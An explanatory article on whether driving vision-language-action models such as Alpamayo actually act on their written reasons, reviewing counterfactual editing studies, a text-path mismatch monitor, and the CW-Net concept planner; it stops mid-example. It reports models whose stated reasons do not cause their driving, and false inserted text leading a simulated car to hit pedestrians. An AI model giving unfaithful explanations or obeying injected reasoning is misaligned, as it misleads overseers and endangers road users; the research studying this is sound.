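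The delay is much longer on other hardware. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, ran the released 10-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer. It needed about four seconds to produce one trajectory, during which a car at motorway speed would cover some 120 metres. The traces were only 11 to 20 tokens long, but at about ten tokens a second they took between one and two seconds to write. Jeon, Lee and colleagues suggest that a model this slow could still work alongside a faster one as a safety check.

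Jeon and colleagues also sped up Alpamayo 1 when it proposes several trajectories. By default, the model writes a separate trace for each one, and six took 13.3 seconds. They made all six share a single trace and removed some other delays, which cut the time to 4.1 seconds. Sharing the trace made the trajectories slightly less accurate (0.743 m from the human path instead of 0.725 m).

Carmakers could save more time by distilling to a model that writes no text. In NVIDIA's own test, a version that produced only a trajectory took 29 milliseconds instead of 99.

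## Tests of whether written reasons steer the car

Every layer of Alpamayo's action expert can draw on the camera images as well as the written reasons, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), so the model may plan a path without using those reasons. Researchers can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change the written reasons, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes.

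Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Alpamayo 1 had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also had reinforcement learning. AutoVLA writes its path as a continuation of its text. ORION has a planner that receives a compressed summary of the model's reasoning rather than the words. The tests used 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset and 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset.

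### Five edits and a paraphrase

The researchers let each model write its reasons and plan a path as usual. They then put an edited text in place of the original and had the model plan again from the same images:

| Edit | What replaces the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" disappears |
| Filler | Dots of the same length | A sentence about keeping in lane becomes a column of dots |
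| Swap | A decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow the car in front |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left around a truck becomes nudging right |
| Negate | A standard sentence that contradicts the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the path is clear |

Delete and filler test whether the model needs any text at all. The other three test whether it matters what the text means.

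A neural network can react to any change in its input, even when the new sentence means the same as the old one. The researchers therefore also had each model plan from a paraphrase of its original text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of each edit. For edit *T* in scene *s*, the result is

Δ_T(*s*) = *d*_T(*s*) − *d*_P(*s*)

where *d*_T(*s*) is the average distance between the path after the edit and the original path, and *d*_P(*s*) is the same distance for the paraphrase.

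Suppose a model writes that it will nudge right around a stopped truck. These invented distances show how far its path moves when the researchers reword the sentence and when they change "right" to "left":

| Time | Path moves after rewording | Path moves after reversing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 4 s | 0.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 6 s | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |
| Average | 0.2 m | 0.9 m |

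The effect of the changed meaning is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 metres. The researchers compared this with how far the path moves when they blank out the camera images. If blanking the images moves the path by 3.5 metres on average, the changed meaning has 0.7/3.5 = 20% of that effect.

The subtraction can hide an effect because it ignores direction. If rewording moves the path 0.3 metres to the left and the edit moves it 0.3 metres to the right, the formula gives zero, although the two new paths are 0.6 metres apart.

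### How far the paths moved

These are the average results in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
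| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depend much more on having some text than on what the text means. On DriveLM, giving AutoVLA a decision from a different scene moved its path 1.2 centimetres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it 45 centimetres more than a paraphrase did.

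Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had almost exactly the same effect as rewording it, but all three changes of meaning moved the path by around half a metre or more. The mistake edit had the largest effect, at 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo 1.5 can apparently choose a path without its text, probably because the images already contain what the text describes, but a wrong text can change its path.

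Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and driving is often weaker than the text suggests. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo 1.5 it depends on whether 19.46% is a small effect.

### Is blanking the cameras a fair yardstick?

Blanking the cameras removes nearly all of the model's information about the road, so the effect of almost any change to a sentence will look small by comparison. It is also a poor way to compare models, because if a model makes little use of its cameras, its output will barely change when they go blank, and the effect of changing the text will look large in proportion.

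A better yardstick would be how far the path would move if the model fully followed the new text, which depends on the decision. A nudge might take a car 1.5 metres to one side of its lane position. If the model followed a text that reversed the nudge, the two paths would end about 3 metres apart. In the mistake edit, the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path moved by 2.09 metres on average, about 70% of that distance. But if the new text changes a stop into carrying on, the paths should end much further apart. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres, while one that carries on covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds of the planned path. The difference is 39 metres, and 2.09 metres is only about 5% of that. The published averages combine both kinds of decision, so they can't show how far the model followed the text in either.

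The shift can also matter for safety, whatever its percentage, depending on its direction. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so a sideways shift of 2.09 metres would put it well into the next lane. The same shift along the road would only make the car reach the same place a fraction of a second earlier or later. The average distance doesn't distinguish sideways shifts from shifts along the road.

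Another difficulty with editing text is that the new text usually contradicts the images. If a false statement that the road is clear doesn't change how a model drives, the model may be ignoring its text altogether or giving more weight to the camera images. A passenger would want the second kind of model, but both would score badly on this test.

### When false text causes a crash

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) avoided some of this contradiction by testing models on an empty simulated road. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with sentences about braking for a car that wasn't there. This moved the point the model planned to reach in two seconds back by only 0.39 metres on average. But a car replans many times a second, and the differences accumulated when the researchers inserted the false text at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 metres behind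 where it would otherwise have been.

They then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own text, the car always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text made no difference. So the text can override the images when an obstacle is small or off to the side, which is also when a human supervisor is most likely to miss it.

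These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo was trained on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may interpret simulated ones less well and so depend more on its text. They therefore consider their measurements upper limits. When Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory texts in *CausalDriveBench*, its path didn't change, but they tried this on only one scene. Together, the three studies suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its path and that the size of this influence depends heavily on how clearly the images show what to do.

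ORION's text matched its driving best in Nguyen's tests. The match was at least 74% in every type of scene, while Alpamayo 1.5's fell as low as 13% as the car approached a stopped vehicle, because Alpamayo had often slowed to a crawl by then while its text still called for it to slow down. Yet the meaning of ORION's text had no sensible effect on its planned path. Substituting text from a moment when ORION was braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres, and so did the same words in random order. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by almost twice as much. ORION seems to work out its text and its path separately from the same images, so the two usually agree even though the text doesn't cause the car to brake.

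This is dangerous for anyone who judges an explanation by whether it fits what the car does. A driver who watched ORION for an hour would repeatedly see its reasons match its braking, and would reasonably conclude that the reasons explained the braking.

### A nudge left on a road that bends right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models do what they write when nobody edits the text. They took every scene in which a model wrote that it would go left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on:

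| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

On this measure, Alpamayo's statements about direction look no better than chance. But the measure has a serious flaw, because it compares the car's path with its initial heading even when the road bends. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" on a road that bent to the right. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict the text. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car did nudge left, from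 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

Even a bend that most drivers would hardly notice can cause this. On a curve of radius *R*, a car that travels *s* metres ends up about *s*²/(2*R*) metres to the side of its starting direction. At 10 metres per second, a 6.4-second path is 64 metres long, so a path nudged 1.5 metres to the left will still end on the right if the road bends right with a radius of less than about 1.4 kilometres. A smaller version of the problem occurs on a straight road if the car starts out pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, because after 64 metres the lane is 1.1 metres to one side of where the car was pointing.

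If left and right bends are about equally common, a model that nudges correctly on bends will end up on the stated side about half the time. The researchers found a rate close to this, so the result fits both a model whose text is unrelated to its path and one that nearly always does what it writes. The test works better for turns at junctions, where the path goes many metres to one side. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so its text probably described turns more often.

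AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction 93% of the time on DriveLM, but swapping in another scene's decision hardly changed the path. The high score therefore doesn't show that the text steers the car, either. The model also receives driving instructions, which may determine both what it writes and where it goes.

Measuring from the lane centre solves the problem with bends. Yu and colleagues had people compare text and path in 100 cases where Alpamayo 1.5's text was sensible and true to the scene. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74. Their cases included speed as well as direction, and they had already discarded a third of the texts as unreliable, so 74% isn't directly comparable with 46%. Still, their finding suggests the chance-level result mostly reflects the measure.

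### Removing the object that the text names

When a model writes "Slowing for the cyclist," researchers can test that explanation by removing the cyclist from the scene. If the car still slows by the same amount, the cyclist was not needed to make it slow.

Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object that each model gave as its reason. They marked the object in every camera image, and the software filled in the background behind it. The software also removed shadows and reflections, which could have revealed that something had been there. Five people rated its edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average, and the researchers discarded scenes in which traces of the object remained. They produced edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo 1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, then had the models write new reasons and plan new paths.

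None of the models kept citing an object after it had disappeared. This is reassuring, but any model that describes what is in front of it would pass this test. The result shows that the text depends on the images, but not whether the path depends on the text.

The paths did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but no count, so we don't know how common they are.

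Even a clear result from this test can make an incomplete explanation look false. If a car has two sufficient reasons to slow, such as a cyclist and a red light, and its text mentions only one, the car will still slow when that one is removed.

### Training a model without reasons

A year earlier, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had approached the question differently in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, by removing the reasons during training. They built DriveMind, a collection of about 50,000 examples, from recordings of real driving. Each example had camera images, a written explanation and the human driver's path. It also had what they call priors, which are the car's current motion, its recent positions and its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations with the driver's path included in its input.

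They then trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each combination below and measured how well each copy planned the next three seconds. One score compares the copy's plans with recorded drives, and the other measures its driving in a simulator. Higher is better for both.

| What the model worked with | Recorded drives | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and written reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
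| Images and priors, no reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasons, priors without recent positions | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasons, route only | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Images and reasons, no priors | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the written reasons barely changed the models' plans, while removing the information on speed, movement and route made the plans much worse. The researchers propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which says that training teaches these models to plan from that information and that the written reasons are a by-product that doesn't influence the plan.

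In the third row, a model given no images planned as well as any other, which suggests that the test is too easy. For most three-second stretches of ordinary driving, continuing along the route at the present speed is a good plan. The researchers acknowledge that the scores reflect this weakness. A test that doesn't require images can't show whether reasoning would help in the situations that call for it.

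The low scores in the last two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the model needs the car's speed, but even a model that reasoned perfectly would need it, because pictures of the road alone are not enough to predict where a car will be in three seconds.

Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which the researchers left the images unchanged but mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so a car that had been drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The model's planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but its text did not. In every case the researchers inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction. A driver reading it would have expected the car to move in the opposite direction to the one planned.

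### Two different questions

Comparing models trained with and without reasons tests whether learning to write reasons makes a model drive better, while editing a finished model's reasons tests whether that model uses what it wrote.

Suppose one model learns to plan entirely from its text, and another, trained without text, learns to plan just as well from the car's speed and route. The training comparison would show no benefit from reasons, but editing the first model's text would ruin its planned path.

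Learning to explain driving may improve a model's paths even if the model ignores its text when it drives. The training may teach it to notice things that matter, such as a pedestrian's direction of travel. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, says that making a model faster may preserve the benefits of training on reasons but not the link between reasons and actions. So the improvement NVIDIA found when it trained models to write full traces doesn't show that the traces are faithful.

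Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. Someone trying to understand why a car braked on a particular occasion needs faithful reasoning, though a buyer choosing a model may care mainly about functional reasoning.

Song and colleagues tested both. The current version of their study includes an edit to a finished model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as having none. When Song and colleagues replaced the written driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, the score on recorded drives fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This supports their hypothesis for the model they trained, but reporting how far the paths moved would have been more informative, since two different paths can get the same score.

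### What training for agreement achieves

NVIDIA's developers are more optimistic, because Alpamayo-R1's text and path agreed more often when the model was rewarded for matching them. NVIDIA also credits reinforcement learning with improving this agreement in Alpamayo 1.5.

The editing tests partly support this. Two independent groups found that Alpamayo 1.5's path depends more on its text than Alpamayo 1's does. In one group's test, swapping the decision moved the path by 0.48 metres in the newer model and 0.07 metres in the older one. The other group, Nguyen and colleagues, found effects three to five times weaker in the older model. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, though. Manalu and colleagues treat it as the only difference between the two models, but Nguyen and colleagues note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Song and colleagues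 got no such improvement from reinforcement learning, but they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correct format, not agreement between text and path.

Agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because the model can earn the reward in two ways. It can learn to make its path follow its text, or it can learn to write text that predicts the path it would have chosen anyway. Comparing the two outputs doesn't show which it learned. Foutter and colleagues point out that a path produced only through the text must agree with it, but a path that agrees with the text may have been produced another way. To be faithful in their strict sense, the model would have to choose its path using only the explanation, with no direct influence from the images.

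They also compared Alpamayo's text before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes, with a person judging whether each text fitted the scene. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. We would expect this if training had partly improved how the model gets from images to a path without using the text.

Measures of agreement are themselves rough. Yu and colleagues built a checker that uses the same list of simple actions as NVIDIA's reward, and compared its verdicts with people's. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches that people identified and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matches. NVIDIA's own program may do better, but a reward based on such rules will sometimes penalize a model for a correct nudge on a bend. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a model for driving through roadworks whose reward may have the same problem, because it compares the stated direction with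 the path's average curvature.

### Uses for text that may be unfaithful

Text that doesn't steer the car can still help people notice a bad path. If a model writes that it will change lanes but its path heads into the kerb, at least one of the two is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing how the model produced either. For the 100 sensible texts that Yu and colleagues examined, 27% of the paths that didn't match the text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did.

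They built an automatic monitor to look for such mismatches. Its best version gave Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, the text, the path and the car's position in its lane. This version flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple check on the distance to other road users flagged 4 of the unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms.

This is nowhere near good enough to alert a driver. Alpamayo can plan ten times a second, so if one safe path in five sets off the alarm, the driver would get about two false alarms a second. Ordinary driving would probably produce fewer, because the researchers picked scenes for their variety. However, people had removed the unreliable third of the texts before the test, which nobody could do in a moving car. Most of the rejected texts described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that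 was in the next lane.

The monitor is more useful to engineers, who can run it over thousands of hours of recordings and look only at the flagged moments. A false alarm then wastes a minute of their time rather than frightening a driver. When they find a bad path, they can test the text as a hypothesis. If the text gives a parked van as the reason, they can remove the van from the images and run the model again.

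If a written explanation does not reflect the model's real reason for an action, the driver can use it only as a prompt to check the road. "Slowing for the cyclist" may alert the driver to a cyclist they had missed, and whether slowing is right depends on what is in the road, whatever the model's reason was.

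## A test car that shows the concepts its planner uses

A model can write out reasons that have no effect on the path it chooses. Engineers can prevent this by making the planner score its options using only the explanation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, used a method they call a concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) to build such a planner around concepts like "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist", and tried it in one of Motional's cars. *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026, with new online studies.

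### Replacing the planner's last layer

Motional's experimental planner starts from a description of the scene, *s*, which the perception system provides and which covers the car, other road users, the map and the route. The original planner then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder *H* condenses the description into a list of numbers, *h* = *H*(*s*).
2. A generator *G* proposes several possible trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
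3. A second encoder *E* combines the scene with each trajectory to give another list of numbers, *z*ᵢ = *E*(*h*, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer *R* turns each of these lists into one score, *r*ᵢ = *R*(*z*ᵢ), which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving.

The planner picks the trajectory with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that finds scores that would make the experts' choices rank highest.

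A driver can't learn much from *z*ᵢ, because its numbers have no names. CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the fourth with two new ones:

*c*ᵢ = *C*(*z*ᵢ), then *r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*c*ᵢ)

The concept classifier *C* gives each trajectory one number per concept, and a new reward layer, *R*′, computes each trajectory's reward from those numbers alone. The planner again picks the trajectory with the highest reward, and the dashboard shows that trajectory's concept numbers as percentages.

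The researchers froze *H*, *G* and *E*, so training could not change them, and trained *C* and *R*′ together. *C* learned to match labels that describe the type of each scene. *R*′ learned to prefer whichever trajectory the original planner had chosen, using a cross-entropy loss. In its usual form, this loss is

−log( exp(*r*′ of the original planner's choice) / sum of exp(*r*′) over all the trajectories )

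The loss is close to zero when the original planner's choice scores far above the alternatives. CW-Net therefore learns to drive by copying the original planner, including its faults. This suited the researchers, who wanted to explain the planner's odd behaviour rather than fix it.

### Choosing between braking and carrying on

Suppose the planner has only two trajectories to choose from, and *R*′ multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results. The numbers in this example are invented. The dashboard would show each score as a percentage, calculated as 1/(1 + *e*^−score).

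| Concept | Weight | Score for braking | Score for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 1 | 1.0 (73%) | −1.0 (27%) |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.5 | −0.6 (35%) | −0.6 (35%) |
| Close to cyclist | 0.5 | −5.0 (0.7%) | −5.0 (0.7%) |
| **Reward** | | **−1.8** | **−3.8** |

The car brakes because braking scores −1.8, which is higher than the −3.8 for carrying on. "Approaching stopped vehicle" accounts for the whole difference, since the other two concepts score the same for both trajectories. If the original planner would also have braked, the training loss for this scene is about 0.13. If it would have carried on, the loss is about 2.13, and training would adjust *C* and *R*′ to make braking score lower.

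The score for the first concept, "approaching stopped vehicle", depends on the trajectory as well as the scene, because the classifier works from *z*ᵢ, which combines the two. Human drivers usually slow down in recorded scenes with this label, so a braking trajectory probably resembles those scenes more than one that carries on. The 73% on the dashboard therefore measures how closely the scene and trajectory together resemble a type of recorded driving, and only indirectly indicates whether there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

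### Stopping beside parked cars

Kenny and colleagues tested the car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver supervised it, an engineer ran the software, and a researcher directed the tests. The dashboard showed a map of detected objects, the planned trajectory in green, and the concept percentages. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's Tomov (2026) describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so the car often behaved in ways that could puzzle its driver.

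In one place, the car repeatedly stopped just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display gave a high percentage for "Close to another vehicle", which suggested that the reason was a row of parked cars. To check this, the driver took the wheel, moved the car farther from the parked cars, and switched self-driving back on. The percentage fell and the car set off. The driver had learned that this car needs more room beside parked cars than a person would.

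The check was informative but imperfect, because moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. Removing the parked cars would have been better.

According to a footnote, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net for this episode that calculates the concepts alongside the original reward layer, without feeding them into the choice. So "Close to another vehicle" can't have caused the car to stop. It was still a good clue, because the classifier and the original reward layer work from the same *z*ᵢ. But a driver watching the dashboard would not have known that, unlike in the usual CW-Net, the concepts shown played no part in the choice.

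### Braking for a vehicle that was not there

At another spot, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that it was stopping for the cone. But shortly before each stop, "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked on the display, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and the driver gave up the belief about the cone. The runs with and without the cone were almost identical. With the recordings aligned in time, the distance between them was 1.12 for the concept's percentage and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of over 200 for random events.

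This is a better experiment than the one with the parked cars because only one thing changed. Kenny and colleagues conclude that it confirms the planner had mistaken the scene for one with a stopped vehicle. It shows that the car didn't need the cone to stop, but the result would be the same under any explanation that leaves out the cone, such as an error in the map at that spot. The evidence for the concept itself is its timing and the car's tendency, across the road tests, to slow when the percentage rose above 50%.

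CW-Net allows a more direct test. An engineer could replay the scene, lower the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" without changing the others, and see whether the planner now carries on.

Even then, nobody would know what made the planner detect a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show which type of training scene the current scene resembles, but not which feature of the scene is responsible. They suggest combining it with an earlier version of their method, which compared scenes with particular examples from the training data.

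### A cyclist the planner ignored

The last test was whether the car would stop for a cyclist. The driver drove manually toward the cyclist, then switched to self-driving at a speed that felt safe, which set the car's speed. The car stopped every time, so the driver assumed it was responding to the cyclist, but "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout.

Over several runs, the driver noticed the low number and became more careful. At first the car took a running start from well back. In a second round of tests, the driver started it from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

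The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. The car's built-in safety rules overrode the planner and stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes this as an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* points out that the display prompted the caution and investigators established the cause afterwards, so the MIT News article is too generous in crediting the explanations with revealing all of this.

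This episode is the most valuable because the car's behaviour showed no sign of a problem. Without the display, each successful stop would have made a driver more confident in a planner that could not take cyclists into account.

The driver was also a little lucky, because a low reading could mean either that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the classifier was bad at recognising cyclists. In the 2024 version, the classifier's accuracy score for this concept was 0.00, so the reading would have been low around any cyclist. Let *q* be the chance, before looking at the display, that the planner ignores cyclists, and *u* the chance of a low reading when the planner does take the cyclist into account. If an ignored cyclist always gives a low reading, the chance that the planner ignores cyclists, given a low reading, is *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*u*). If *q* is 10%, a low reading raises that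 chance to 53% when the classifier misses one cyclist in ten, but leaves it at 10% when the classifier never recognises cyclists.

The missing inputs probably explain both problems, because a classifier can't detect a cyclist when its inputs contain no information about one. Kenny and colleagues also suggest that there were too few training scenes with cyclists or that the training loss was ineffective, but the missing inputs would be enough on their own. Nobody in the car could have known this at the time. Slowing down was still sensible, because it does little harm and not slowing down might mean hitting someone.

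It's harder to say how much of the change was due to the display, because there was only one driver, the slower runs always came second, and nobody repeated the sequence with the display off.

### Driving well while naming concepts badly

Adding an explanation to a planner could make it drive worse, so Kenny and colleagues checked for this in simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark for planners. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. With CW-Net, every measure in the 2024 version stayed within 1% of the original, and Tomov gives the same figure in 2026. This is good evidence that the method does little harm to driving quality, at least for this planner.

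The concept classifier did much less well. On data that it had not trained on, the 2024 version reports these averages:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of classifications that are right | 54% |
| Recall | Share of the scenes with a concept in which the classifier reports it | 77% |
| Precision | Share of the classifier's reports that are right | 23% |
| F1 | A combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.31 |

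A precision of 23% means that, on average across the concepts, more than three out of four reports of a concept are wrong. The later version may do better. MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples, each labelled with several concepts, and says this made it accurate in a wide range of settings. However, The Rundown mentions concept classification errors in the supplementary results of the *Nature* paper.

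A display this inaccurate would be useless as a guide to what is on the road, but it can still be useful as a guide to the planner, because a faithful report of a mistake helps the driver catch it. Frequent errors also make the label's meaning less precise, though. If "Approaching stopped vehicle" comes on beside cones, kerbs and bins as well as stopped vehicles, a driver who takes it to mean that the planner is treating something ahead as a stopped vehicle is only roughly right.

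### Did the explanations persuade other people?

One safety driver is a very small sample, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the three episodes online for 120 people. In the control half of the design, people saw a generic explanation instead of CW-Net's concepts. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. In the 2024 version, agreement averaged 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without them, a very large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

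The concepts clearly changed people's minds. This is unsurprising, because a message that the car is close to another vehicle suggests a different reason for stopping than a drop-off zone. In all three episodes, the driver's first belief was wrong and the display pointed away from it, so someone who always believed the display would have done perfectly. Testing whether people were judging the explanation would have required episodes in which the driver was right and the display was misleading. With a precision of 23%, such episodes would have been easy to find.

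The studies in the *Nature* version gave participants a harder task: predicting what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. Another analysed results from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, a tougher comparison than a generic message. Participants shown the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including in surprising events.

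The situations in these studies came from roads in Las Vegas. Tomov describes CW-Net as operating on a car on public roads there, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving during the recordings. The recordings therefore can't show how a supervising driver would respond while the planner was in control. The Rundown also notes that nobody has yet established whether the system reduces crashes.

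### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues describe CW-Net's explanations as "causally faithful". Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees", and Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The same project's cyclist test is a counterexample, because the car braked even though no concept triggered it and the planner had chosen to keep going.

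In the main version of CW-Net, the reward layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores determine which trajectory the planner prefers. This is an advance on a written rationale. But the guarantee doesn't cover the perception system and the encoders, which come before this step, or the safety backup, which comes after it.

In a car like this one, low percentages for every concept during hard braking suggest that the backup is braking instead of the planner, probably because a collision is close. They are therefore a reason to let the car keep braking. Suppose the car brakes for a cyclist hidden from the driver by a van. A driver who forgets about the backup might see the low percentages, conclude that the planner has no reason to brake, and press the accelerator, which could hit the cyclist. A dashboard light showing that the backup had taken over would make this mistake much easier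 to avoid.

The link between the concepts and the choice is also less readable than it sounds. The dashboard shows the concepts for the chosen trajectory, but the planner chose it by comparison with the others. And as the 2024 version describes the network, the classifier produces raw scores, which the display converts to percentages. Very different raw scores can look the same once the display has converted them. Here is the earlier example again with different invented scores for carrying on:

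| Concept | Weight | Score for braking | Score for carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 1 | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.5 | −0.6 (35%) | −0.6 (35%) |
| Close to cyclist | 0.5 | −5.0 (0.7%) | −9.0 (0.01%) |
| **Reward** | | **−1.8** | **−3.8** |

The car brakes by the same margin as before, and the driver sees the same three percentages. This time, the cyclist concept decided the choice, although the dashboard would show it at only about 1%. "Approaching stopped vehicle" made no difference, but a driver would think it caused the braking because it is shown at 73%.

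So an explanation can be faithful, in the sense that the planner used only these concepts, even when the concept that stands out on the display is not the one that mattered. How often this happens depends on the trained network and can't be determined from the diagram of its layers.

### Time to read the display

According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. They also acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that a display in a production car must not distract drivers.

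The road episodes fit this description. The driver grew wary around the cyclist over several runs, and the crew found the other two mistakes because the car kept stopping in the same place and they could stop to investigate. No one had to read a percentage and act on it within a second or two.

A driver could quickly check a single label for a stopped vehicle against the road. The cyclist problem is much harder to catch in traffic, because the driver would have to notice that a number had not risen when it should have. A two-second look at the dashboard would also take the driver's eyes off the cyclist while the car travelled 28 metres at 50 km/h.

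For now, the display suits test drivers and engineers better than ordinary drivers. A test driver can repeat a run, and an engineer can review the recorded percentages afterwards, as Motional's team did. Tomov says the explanation helped them understand, predict and eventually fix the stop beside the cone.

### Measuring how much each concept contributes

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a network's output comes from the concepts present in a scene. They also designed a new version, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), to increase that share. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both papers, so the group is partly checking its own method.

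CCW-Net also wraps a frozen network, but it can represent each concept with several numbers instead of one. These numbers form a vector, which has a length and a direction. The length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and the direction encodes how it applies in this case. When a concept is absent, training pushes its vector towards zero, and by design a zero vector adds nothing to the output.

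Training then penalises the network for breaking certain rules. Let *b* be the output with every concept set to zero, and let *d*ⱼ be the change from *b* when only concept *j* is switched on.

- **Sufficiency:** *b* plus the *d*ⱼ of the concepts that are present should equal the expert's output.
- **Independence:** *b* plus the *d*ⱼ of all the concepts should equal the network's actual output, so that no effect depends on a combination of concepts.
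- **Necessity:** switching on a concept that is absent should leave the output unchanged.

An optional fourth rule, presence, requires each concept that is present to carry at least an equal share of the effect.

Here is an invented case from one of their test tasks, in which a simulated aircraft follows another one. The aircraft is in "lead pursuit" and climbing, the expert's pitch command is 0.8, and *b* is zero. The network's concepts contribute as follows:

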